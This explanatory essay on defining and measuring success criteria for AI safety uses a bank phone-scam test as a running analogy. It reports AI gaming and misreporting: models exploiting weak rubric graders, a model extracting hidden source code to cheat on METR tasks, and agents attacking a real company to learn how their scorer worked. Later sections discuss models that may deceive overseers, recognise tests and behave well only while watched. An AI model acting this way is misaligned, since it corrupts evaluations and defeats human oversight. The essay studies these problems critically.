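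Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely settle the criteria before judging some outputs. Their study can't show that this is always true, because it involved only nine people spending up to 40 minutes on a low-stakes task. But it seems true of Draft 4, which counts a genuine caller as turned away if the customer says she doesn't believe the caller or hangs up. If a daughter forgets her family code, the call is blocked before her mother's phone rings, so her mother can't do either. The auditors would have to treat this as an unclear case and replace the call. A careful reader might have spotted the gap in advance, but the first blocked call would make it obvious.

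The change from "all" to "most" is more worrying. The two participants may have realised they were being too strict. But Shankar and colleagues say that participants reinterpreted their criteria to fit the model's behaviour better, which is also what someone would do if they were weakening a criterion to let the model pass.

#### Testing a rubric on real attempts

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tries to automate this kind of learning for spreadsheet tasks. AI models attempt a task, and a grader judges each attempt on every item in a rubric. A separate model then compares the verdicts with the attempts to find faults in the rubric, another repairs them, and the grader judges again with the new version.

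Their running example is a user who asks for a "Total" column and wants the other sheets left alone. The rubric checks the column's label, its sums, and whether the other sheets have changed. One attempt uses formulas that will update if the sales figures change, and another pastes in the numbers. The user would presumably prefer the formulas, but both attempts get full marks because the rubric doesn't check for them. This omission can be hard to notice until somebody compares the two attempts.

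Hasanbeig and colleagues look for four kinds of fault, which have close equivalents in phone scams:

| Fault | What the attempts reveal | Phone-scam example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair | Good attempts fail | A real daughter fails because she used a borrowed phone |
| Incomplete | Attempts differ in an important way but get the same marks | Two systems stop the same number of impostors, but only one also blocks hospitals |
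| Doesn't discriminate | Every attempt gets the same verdict | Every bank shows a warning before a transfer |
| Can't be checked | The verdict changes when the grader repeats it | "The customer felt confident" |

An item that every attempt passes may still be worth keeping, because it might be a safety requirement that everyone happens to meet.

On 259 spreadsheet tasks, RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5 percent of wrong outputs, compared with 42.6 percent for rubrics the same model wrote from only the task and original spreadsheet. RubricCraft's repairs to its draft rubrics don't seem to explain this improvement, because the unrepaired drafts did about as well. For those drafts, the model had more detailed instructions and could see how the correct spreadsheet differed from the original.

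Repairs based on attempts by three different models were more informative. AI reviewers checked 19 of them and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. The reviewers also found mistakes in the benchmark's own reference answers for 11 of the 19 tasks. The harmful repairs had problems such as accepting a mistake that all three models had made. Two of the models were OpenAI's, so the three may share more mistakes than models from three separate companies would.

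A bank that compared its customers with each other could make the same mistake. If nearly all of them read out passcodes to anyone who claimed to be from the fraud department, the bank might conclude that the criterion was too strict.

#### Revising without moving the goalposts

The best remedy for criteria drift is to try the criterion on a pilot, revise it, and freeze it before the real test. Draft 4 already lets the bank and the auditors change the wording until the first call of the real test. Before then, they could stage 40 pilot calls, discuss any that surprised them, and leave all 40 out of the final result.

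Later changes are dangerous even when each one sounds sensible. If the bank's customers accept exactly 2 percent of impostor calls, the bank has a 5 percent chance of meeting Draft 4's limit of two acceptances in 313 calls. If it can find a good reason to excuse one acceptance afterwards, its chance of passing rises to about 13 percent, and if it can excuse two, to about 25 percent. The result can be biased even if the bank persuades the auditors with honest arguments, because it looks for excuses only when it is failing.

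A pilot will miss some problems. A 40-call pilot has about a 45 percent chance of missing a problem that affects one call in fifty (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45). If the real test reveals a gap in the criterion, the auditors should report the result under the original wording, then show how the revised wording would have changed it. Somebody who doesn't know the results should write the revision. If the bank passes because of the family-code app, the auditors can report that it met the criterion and explain why this means little.

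### When people are rewarded for passing

Suppose the head of fraud gets a bonus if the bank passes Draft 4. He could teach customers never to send $500 after an urgent phone call. They would do well on the test, in which the caller always asks for $500 or a passcode, but might do no better against an impostor who wants $400 in gift cards.

Economists call this Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, in a line quoted in *Embedded Agency* (2019), that any observed statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A more familiar version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways in which this happens:

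| Variant | What goes wrong | Phone-scam example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the best score also selects for luck | The bank tries 20 training courses on 30 customers each, and the winner was partly lucky |
| Extremal | The measure stops tracking the goal at extreme values | Blocking a few suspicious numbers helps, but blocking every unknown number cuts customers off |
| Causal | Acting on the measure doesn't change the goal | Cautious people install detectors and lose less money, but giving everyone a detector doesn't make them cautious |
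| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | Robocallers rent their own numbers to get level A |

Luck is the easiest of these to handle, because the bank can retest the winning course on new customers and expect a lower score. *Embedded Agency* says the extremal kind is harder to anticipate, since everything can look fine until someone optimizes too hard.

Pushing too hard on a measure can waste effort or do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong versions of the law. They prove that which one occurs depends on the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, especially on how often that gap is very large. Teaching customers to refuse one particular request would probably waste effort, but blocking every unknown caller could do harm.

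#### What happens when AI models train on rubrics

AI developers often train models by rewarding them for meeting a criterion. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Too much training against a learned grader eventually lowers the scores the model gets from a better grader, according to *RubricArmor* (2026), which reviews research on this problem. One of the studies it cites, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), considered the models of its time too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, but warned that later models might be able to.

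In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap but makes many mistakes, graded the answers against rubrics in some runs, and GPT-OSS-120B, which is more expensive but much more accurate, graded them in others. A panel of three leading models from different companies, which was not used in training, judged the answers on the same rubrics.

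The researchers wanted to know whether the model was really improving or just exploiting its grader's mistakes. They looked at the rubric items that the training grader had only just begun to pass, weighted by importance, and calculated:

exploitation rate = (new passes that all three panel members reject) / (all new passes)

With the weak grader, this rate rose during training from 39 to 65 percent for medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent for science. By the end, the panel judged most of the new passes undeserved. With the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15 and 28 percent and didn't rise. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark that wasn't part of the training, the score of the model trained with the weak grader peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the score of the model trained with the strong grader kept rising.

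The grader mistakenly gave full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part item, never stated what the item required, or were merely on the right topic. A grader of phone calls could similarly credit a customer with "hung up and rang her bank" when she had only hung up.

Better grading reduced the problem but didn't solve it. The panel compared answers from a model trained on medical questions with the strong grader to those of the original model. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent when they didn't. They found the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

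The judges without a rubric could have been wrong, since Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against human experts only on individual rubric items. But Hasanbeig and colleagues note that LLM judges usually favour longer answers, and these judges preferred the shorter ones, so their preference is hard to dismiss as bias.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics were lopsided. About 90 percent of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9 percent rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of "include" items the model passed rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of "avoid" items fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. This is only a correlation, and the researchers didn't test whether a more balanced rubric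 would have prevented the decline.

If a bank graded its staff on whether they mentioned ten scam warnings, staff would probably recite all ten, and customers would stop listening. The bank's rubric should also penalise unnecessary warnings and false information.

#### Keeping a check that nobody is rewarded for

Researchers have proposed several ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* describes how to repair a rubric's faults before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that the rubric varies during training. The bank could similarly vary the caller's story and the amount he asks for.

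*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies exploitation more closely by planting known biases in a grader. The researchers can then tell when a model starts to exploit them, and test whether an AI agent can detect the exploitation from the training records.

The best general remedy is probably a second measure that doesn't affect anyone's reward. *Rubric Dropout* grades the same answers with both the training grader and a stronger one from a different family, and tracks the gap between the scores. If the training grader is just too generous, the gap should stay about the same, so a growing gap probably means the model is learning to score well with that particular grader. The bank could compare its Draft 4 results with its customers' real losses. If the test results improve every year but losses to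 impostors don't fall, the bank is probably optimizing for the test rather than protecting customers.

The second measure can't have much influence, though, because if the head of fraud's bonus depends on real losses, he has a reason to reclassify some of them. Another option is to pay him less for passing the test. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe research by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom, who give the example of paying teachers a fixed salary so that they don't neglect creative problem-solving to raise test scores. A smaller reward reduces the head of fraud's temptation to game the test, but it may also reduce the effort he puts into what the test measures well.

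#### One model, three results

Cheating can also make a score almost impossible to interpret. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, uses over 100 programming tasks to estimate a model's "50% time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

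METR (2026) counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. It detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
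|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these ways of scoring a cheating attempt a robust measurement. Counting the attempt as a failure could understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving out such attempts left METR with no data for several of the longer tasks that would have been most informative.

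Suppose a regulator had required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under two of these treatments but not under METR's usual one, although the evidence is the same. The regulator should have said before the test how to treat cheating, as Draft 4 does for customers who guess that a call is a test.

Punishing cheating may also teach models to hide it. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less often, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In August 2026, METR reported that AI agents had attacked a real company during a test, apparently mainly to learn how their scorer worked.

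#### When a correct answer fails

Tests can also give low marks to good work. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have widely used to compare their models. In each problem, a model must fix a real software fault, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Three experts reviewed every problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9 percent and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138.

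In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test looks for a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description, so a working fix fails if its author chose a different name. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include. Another 5.1 percent had miscellaneous faults.

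According to OpenAI's summary, at least 59.4 percent of the audited problems have tests that reject correct solutions. In its more detailed account, that figure also includes faulty problem descriptions, so the share with faulty tests may be a little lower. The audit covered only problems that were difficult for o3, and 59.4 percent of them is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set. The best model had failed only 19 percent of the full set, so faulty problems could account for most of that model's failures.

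Some models passed faulty tests because they had seen the answers. OpenAI found that every model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the model remembered from the software's release notes. This can happen without cheating, because the problems come from public code that many companies use for training. A model that remembered the answer could therefore pass a test that another model failed with a good fix of its own.

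### Precise criteria or expert judgement?

Part of OpenAI's response to the audit is to use expert judgement more. OpenAI cites GDPval, a test in which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. It says this approach takes a lot of resources but is increasingly necessary.

Hasanbeig and colleagues defend explicit criteria. They consider rubrics better than asking a model for an overall judgement, which can depend on the order and length of the answers, and they value being able to check each part of a grade. They found that rubrics often fail, but they would rather repair them than abandon them.

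OpenAI and Hasanbeig and colleagues disagree less than they seem to, because OpenAI is recommending trained people and Hasanbeig and colleagues are criticising AI judges. But the law professors' essay grades showed that people aren't very consistent either. A fair verdict therefore needs several experts, which is expensive, and a bank that fails the test because of their judgement will find it harder to know what to change.

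#### The genie coefficient

In their July 2026 essay *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”*, Schneier and Raghavan propose directly measuring the gap between what people ask for and what they mean. Their test is whether an AI system did what a reasonable person would have understood the request to mean, and they accept that this requires human judgement.

A system can fail in two ways, and can do both at once. It might take a request too literally, as Dionysus did when he let King Midas turn everything he touched to gold. For example, an AI assistant might deal with someone's spam calls by changing her phone number. Or the system might understand the request but harm other people while carrying it out, like the golem of Jewish folklore. For example, an assistant might hack an airline to book a flight.

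To measure this, Schneier and Raghavan would give AI systems realistic tasks with tempting shortcuts that a reasonable person would reject. They would score a system on its worst behaviour and give more weight to failures that do more harm. They would also check whether it completes the task, since a system that refused every request would otherwise get a perfect score. For the same reason, Draft 4 limits how many genuine callers customers can turn away.

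The idea seems useful, but the essay gives neither a formula nor any results, so the word "coefficient" implies too much precision. Measuring it would require people to agree on what a reasonable person would think, and one commenter on Schneier's blog expected lawyers to argue about "reasonable meaning". Another warned that AI systems can, or soon will, recognise when somebody is testing them. If developers competed for a low genie coefficient, Goodhart's law would apply to it as well.

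The bank could use both approaches. It could use Draft 4 to decide whether it has passed, then ask three people who haven't read the criterion to examine the cases of 150 customers who refused the impostor. For each customer, these reviewers would say whether she seems better protected and whether she has lost anything she would mind losing. If they found no bad cases, the true share of bad cases would probably be below 2 percent, by the same 3/*n* rule. If they found several, the bank would revise the criterion before the next test. The reviewers shouldn't be able to change the current verdict, because then the bank wouldn't know in advance what it had to do to pass.

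The three reviewers may still disagree about, say, a widower who is glad he no longer hears from strangers but has missed two calls from the hospital. If they do, they should ask him whether he wants to keep the app.

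## Do the same methods work for broader AI safety goals?

The widower can tell the bank whether he wants to keep the app, and his account shows whether he has lost money. For many AI safety goals, there is no one to ask and no such record to check. A catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims to interview, and a model's answers about its own intentions may be false.

The same methods help with these goals, but they settle less, because outsiders can see less of the evidence. The table below starts with the goal that is easiest to check:

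| Goal | What an outsider can observe | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer people lose money to impostor callers | Payments, complaints and staged calls | Victims who never notice |
| AI companies manage risks well | Published policies and known incidents | Most of what happens inside the company |
| A country could withstand AI-enabled attacks | Hospital beds, trained staff, security standards | Whether these would be enough |
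| A model wouldn't deceive the people in charge of it | Its behaviour in tests | What it would do if it thought nobody was testing it |
| AI never causes a catastrophe | That it hasn't caused one yet | How likely one is next year |

The order reflects only how much outsiders can see, and the last goal may well matter most.

### What AI companies promise and do

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies for finding and limiting catastrophic risks from their most advanced systems. Twelve did so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, and adapted their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

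The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who decides and who checks). A framework gets 0 percent for a criterion it never mentions, 25 percent for partial coverage, 50 percent for moderate coverage, and up to 100 percent for meeting the highest standard. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase like "we may consider".

Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, OpenAI scored 33 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing provision for each criterion would have scored 54 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. They often used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions, so an outsider couldn't tell when a risk had become too high.

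One researcher scored the first three areas and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. This probably made the scores more consistent, but it doesn't show how often two people would agree when scoring separately. A reviewer who sees a score of 25 percent might accept it even if she would have chosen 50 herself. Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and their reasoning for each score, so anyone can check the scores.

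Small differences in the ranking mean little. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, and averaging their scores in the four areas puts them 0.75 points apart. Raising one criterion of average weight from 25 to 50 percent adds about 0.4 points to a company's total, so grading two or three criteria differently could reverse the order. Another rating, by AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues explain that other ratings also count work such as safety research, while theirs counts only what a company's framework commits it to do. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclose this, but Draft 4 would probably have barred them from grading G42.

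The larger problem is validity, because a written promise is a weak proxy for conduct. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a document that describes a model and its test results), although it had promised to share such results. The scores may also underrate a careful company that writes little down. They are best read as a measure of companies' public commitments. Those commitments can matter in court, since a California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. Such a law makes promises more credible but also gives companies a reason to promise less.

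Companies can also rewrite their promises. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version didn't. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had scored. Seven outside reviewers graded companies for the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, and accused the companies of "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers used 37 indicators, and they too relied largely on public material.

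Even when a company does what it says, the effect can be smaller than it looks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company restricted work on a model called Astra on 7 August 2026 because of early evidence of dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59.2 percent, but an increase for other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. This shift was not a failure if the aim was to contain Astra, but it would have undermined an attempt to slow down AI development, much as some fraud may have moved to payments that the British refund rules didn't cover. Outsiders know about the shift only because OpenAI chose to publish the figures.

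### Whether a society is ready

A country's readiness for AI-enabled attacks is harder to define than a company's promises, although much of the data is public. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, borrow a method from disaster planning. They divide readiness into three hidden qualities and choose measurable indicators for each. The last column below applies their categories to phone scams:

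| Category | What it covers | Indicator for cyberattacks | Possible indicator for phone scams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Conditions that make a society easier to harm | Share of people who use internet banking | Share of older people who live alone |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding right after an attack | Number of cybersecurity professionals | Share of banks that can freeze an account at any hour |
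| Adaptive capacity | Longer-term measures that reduce the risk | Security standards for important infrastructure | Share of calls that arrive signed |

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. The results conflict. An international index puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15 percent of government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. Australia ranks fifth in the world on an index of healthcare capacity, but it has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

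Some indicators are also ambiguous. About 30 percent of Australian businesses with at least ten employees reported a cyberattack, compared with an OECD average of about 20 percent. Australian companies may suffer more attacks or may be better at noticing them, just as a rise in scam complaints can mean more fraud or more reporting. The prototype uses Australia's 1.8 million developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as a proxy for its cybersecurity professionals, though most of them presumably do other work. In one entry, "CLAUDE," apparently the AI model, gave an Australian emergency plan a B- against a NATO standard. The entry includes no rubric.

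Gandhi and colleagues didn't combine the indicators into an overall score. This was sensible, because an average would have let a good supply of programmers offset a shortage of hospital beds. They had no definition of adequate readiness and no comparable figures for other countries, so they could say only that Australia might improve in certain areas, such as medical stockpiles and government cybersecurity.

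Real emergencies could help validate the indicators. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines and police, and losses exceeded a billion Australian dollars. Researchers could check whether countries that scored better before the failure recovered faster. That would still be weak evidence of how well countries would cope with an attack by an advanced AI system, which might be nothing like a software fault.

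#### Grades that rest on one person's judgement

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher then at OpenAI, took a much simpler approach in May 2023. In *Scoring Humanity's Progress on AI Governance* (Brundage, 2023), he gave the world letter grades for its preparations for advanced AI. The highest was a B- for shared understanding of the problem. Regulation got a C+ and technical tools a C-. Society's resilience got an F, partly because deepfakes and scams that use synthetic speech were already "running amok".

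The grades are forecasts. Brundage imagined several futures in which AI reaches or exceeds human abilities within the decade, and estimated how people would later judge the progress made by then. He also said he would probably never award an A, because he wanted people to keep looking for gaps.

Brundage is open about all this, but someone else couldn't apply his method. If every voice-cloning scam stopped tomorrow, nobody could work out from the essay whether the F should become a D or a B. But his method lets him consider things the Australian prototype leaves out, such as job losses and whether people can still trust what they see online. His grades would be easier to check if he named two or three observations that would raise each one.

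### Thresholds that developers judge themselves

Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of human control over AI, but decided that the necessary definitions were not developed enough. AI companies have had to write some definitions anyway, particularly for AI systems that speed up AI research. The concern is that such systems could increase models' capabilities faster than people can make the models safe.

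| | OpenAI's "automated research intern" | Anthropic's research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true | A system can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | AI causes a "dramatic" acceleration of research |
| The company's verdict | Reached, September 2026 | Not crossed by Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
| What an outsider could test | Whether a released model can do similar tasks | Whether a released model can replace a researcher on sample projects |
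| What only the company knows | How often its own tasks succeed, and with how much help | How fast its research is going, and why |

OpenAI had announced its goal the previous autumn, with a deadline of September 2026. The goal's definition sets no success rate and no limit on human help, so it is unclear what result would have counted as missing it.

Much of the published evidence measures activity rather than results. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. A researcher who ran four agents for eight hours and discarded all their output would still add four agent-days to that total. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly interprets the figure as the amount of work handed to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

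OpenAI's figures on success are more relevant. An AI classifier judged whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and success rates generally rose between January and July. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which could have raised or lowered the rates. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the successes needed at least one human intervention. Human interns need help too, so a system that needs help with a day's work may still be a useful intern, but a stranger can't tell from the definition how much help would disqualify it.

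A comparison with human interns would be a fairer test. In The Information's *Nvidia’s New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown says he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Working for OpenAI and knowing which work came from the model could bias his judgment. Outside researchers could give the same 100 tasks to interns and to the model, then grade the results without knowing which came from the model.

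#### Measuring acceleration

Anthropic's threshold is harder to check because it depends on what would have happened without AI. In its July 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic said the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers and did not cross the threshold. Even an auditor with every record would have to estimate how quickly the same people would have worked without AI. Frontier Economics had the same difficulty with the British refund rules.

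Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to AI use. Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time, and agents make that half ten times faster. The project now takes 55 percent of the original time (50 percent for the rest and 5 percent for the code), so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI warns that bottlenecks will probably keep overall progress from matching its usage figures. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments in August 2026, but they also had much more computing power than the year before.

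So OpenAI and Anthropic could both be right, even if their models are about equally capable. But their incentives differ, because OpenAI had promised to reach its goal and could celebrate when it did, while Anthropic would presumably have to take extra precautions if a model crossed its threshold. An auditor should therefore look hardest for a goal wrongly declared met at OpenAI and for an overlooked acceleration at Anthropic.

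A company can let a chosen outsider check its private evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines part of Anthropic's risk report from February 2026. METR used public evidence, including its own time-horizon estimates for Claude models, and a private document from Anthropic with an internal review and some results of monitoring for signs of acceleration. An outside review like this is much better than relying on the company's word, but Anthropic selected what was in the document, and the public has to trust METR's reading of it.

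#### Safety levels as a measuring instrument

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, asks whether Anthropic's safety levels measure what they are supposed to. She examined version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. That version sorted models into levels, loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels, and required stricter precautions at higher levels. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so Kasirzadeh treats a model's level as an estimate based on its test results and how the company uses the model.

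She raises six problems:

- The policy assessed one model at a time, although several models below the threshold could be dangerous together.
- It counted only catastrophes that a model "directly caused", which would leave out an arms race that AI helped to start.
- It left the higher levels undefined.
- It gave examples of a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, without justifying the numbers.
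- It relied on red-teaming, in which people try to make a model do harm, and testers may be less inventive than criminals.
- It had no way to hold a developer accountable for putting a model in too low a level.

Better wording could fix the undefined levels. Counting indirect causes would bring the definition closer to what people fear but make it much harder to apply, since historians still disagree about the causes of past wars. Kasirzadeh suggests linking developers' financial obligations to the accuracy of their classifications. That would require knowing a model's true level, which may be impossible before a catastrophe.

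### What a model would do if nobody were testing it

A model's dispositions are what it would do in various situations, including ones nobody can stage. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky gives four reasons a model that looks safe in tests might be unsafe.

He calls the first the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times while hiding his use of banned drugs. If developers change how they train a model and then catch it deceiving people less often, it may have become more honest, but it may also have become better at deception or at judging when it would get caught.

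The King Lear problem is that a model might behave well only while people have power over it. Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave them his kingdom. Developers can't safely give an AI system a real opportunity to take over to see whether it would, and it may recognize that a simulated opportunity isn't real.

Karnofsky compares studying today's AI to testing human medicine on mice, because current systems may lack the abilities that would make future ones dangerous. He compares preparing for AI far beyond human abilities to preparing for first contact with aliens. A method that works on human-level systems might fail on far more capable ones without anyone noticing.

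The problem with the mice has become less serious since Karnofsky wrote that researchers had few examples of AI systems deceiving or manipulating their supervisors. By 2026 they had some serious misbehaviour to study, including GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. Anthropic had described the overall alignment risk from Claude Opus 5 (roughly, the risk that it acts against its developers' intentions) as "very low", but when it later assessed Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it cited "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

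The Armstrong problem, however, may be getting worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to learn how their scorer worked, so they seem to have known they were being scored. This is evidence that models can recognise some tests, but not that they behave better during them, since these agents behaved very badly. METR has warned that later models might learn to hide their misbehaviour, but it has not yet found that they do.

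If a model behaved better in tests it recognised, even a long series of good results could be misleading. Suppose it misbehaves in 20 percent of the situations it believes are real, but recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will then misbehave in only 2 percent of tests. As a result, 149 clean tests, which supported a limit of 2 percent for the bank, would support a limit of only 20 percent for this model in real use. The testers wouldn't know this unless they could estimate how often the model recognised tests.

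Testers could discard runs in which a model writes that it is being tested, as Draft 4 does with customers who guess that a call is a test. But a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Karnofsky describes research that tries to read what happens inside a model, which might reveal this. He also suggests random audits during ordinary use. If a model can't tell which of its actions people will check, it has a reason to behave well all the time, at least until it is powerful enough that getting caught no longer matters.

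### From a test score to real harm

Most published safety tests address simpler questions than these. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (January 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. 170 of them test only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of prompts meant to make a chatbot say something harmful. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already anticipate. Only two look for completely unforeseen behaviour. One of those two tested several AI systems together and found that they can follow one another like a herd.

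The reviewers also found that 79 percent of the benchmarks mainly report a pass rate, in which a rude answer and a recipe for a weapon count as equal failures. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the distinction. About two thirds test a model with a single message, although a scammer can keep asking. The reviewers point out that halving a model's score for toxic language doesn't necessarily halve the harm to its users.

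They make ten recommendations, several of which would link scores to harm. Developers should combine a model's failure rate in the test with an estimate of how often the same situation occurs in real use, and should base severity on evidence. In its simplest form, this is

expected harm = number of conversations × share that are dangerous × failure rate × average harm per failure

Two chatbots with the same test score can cause very different amounts of harm. Suppose each helps with 5 percent of the scam requests in a test and has 10 million conversations a month. If the first gets 10 scam requests per million conversations and the second gets 1,000, the first will help with about 5 a month and the second with about 500. If each request they help with leads to an average loss of $200, the monthly harm is $1,000 for the first and $100,000 for the second.

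The calculation is useful mainly because developers must state their assumptions to do it. But it can be inaccurate when criminals choose which chatbot to use. If the second company halves its failure rate, some scammers will move to the first company's chatbot, raising that company's share of dangerous requests. Total harm could then fall by much less than the formula predicts.

The reviewers recommend a safety margin for such uncertainties. Just as engineers design a bridge to carry more than the heaviest expected load, developers could assume that failures will be several times more common in real use than in the test. But for a new kind of AI system, there may be little evidence for choosing the multiplier. The formula is least helpful for a catastrophe that has never happened, because nobody knows how often the dangerous situation occurs or how likely the model is to fail in it.

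### Arguing that a catastrophe won't happen

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) expresses the criterion for such a goal as a probability. A developer might have to show, for example, that the chance of its AI systems causing a catastrophe while in use is below 0.1 percent. No direct test could establish this, because by the same arithmetic as for the bank's calls, it would take about 3,000 similar releases without a catastrophe, and nobody should run that experiment.

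A safety case is a structured argument that uses many smaller pieces of evidence to support one large claim. Six British industries already use them. The six steps that Clymer and colleagues propose for AI would also work for a smaller danger, such as a new voice model that criminals might use to make scam calls on a massive scale:

1. Define the system and how people will use it. The company describes the model, its filters, the staff who review suspicious calls, and who can buy access.
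2. List the unacceptable outcomes, such as "a gang uses the model to call a million people".
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that nobody can steal the model.
4. Divide the system into parts that are small enough to analyse.
5. Show that each part is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome alone.
6. Show that the parts are unlikely to cause one together. Two filters might each assume that the other is checking for cloned voices.

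The argument for each part can take one of four forms:

| Type of argument | Applied to the voice model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It can't hold a convincing scam call, even after experts train it to | Criminals may find a method that the experts missed |
| Control | It could, but monitoring would stop the calls | The monitoring may fail, or someone may copy the model and run it elsewhere |
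| Trustworthiness | It could, and nothing would stop it, but it reliably refuses | It may behave differently outside the tests |
| Deference | A trusted AI adviser judges that it is safe | People must first show that the adviser is trustworthy |

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as AI systems become more capable. Claims further down the list are also harder for an outsider to check. An auditor can repeat an inability test, but trustworthiness depends on the hidden dispositions that Karnofsky describes. Deference is harder still because AI advisers may share the same mistakes, as LLM graders do. Clymer and colleagues rate sixteen example arguments for how practical they are, how strong they could be, and whether they would work for very powerful systems, and no argument gets full marks on all three.

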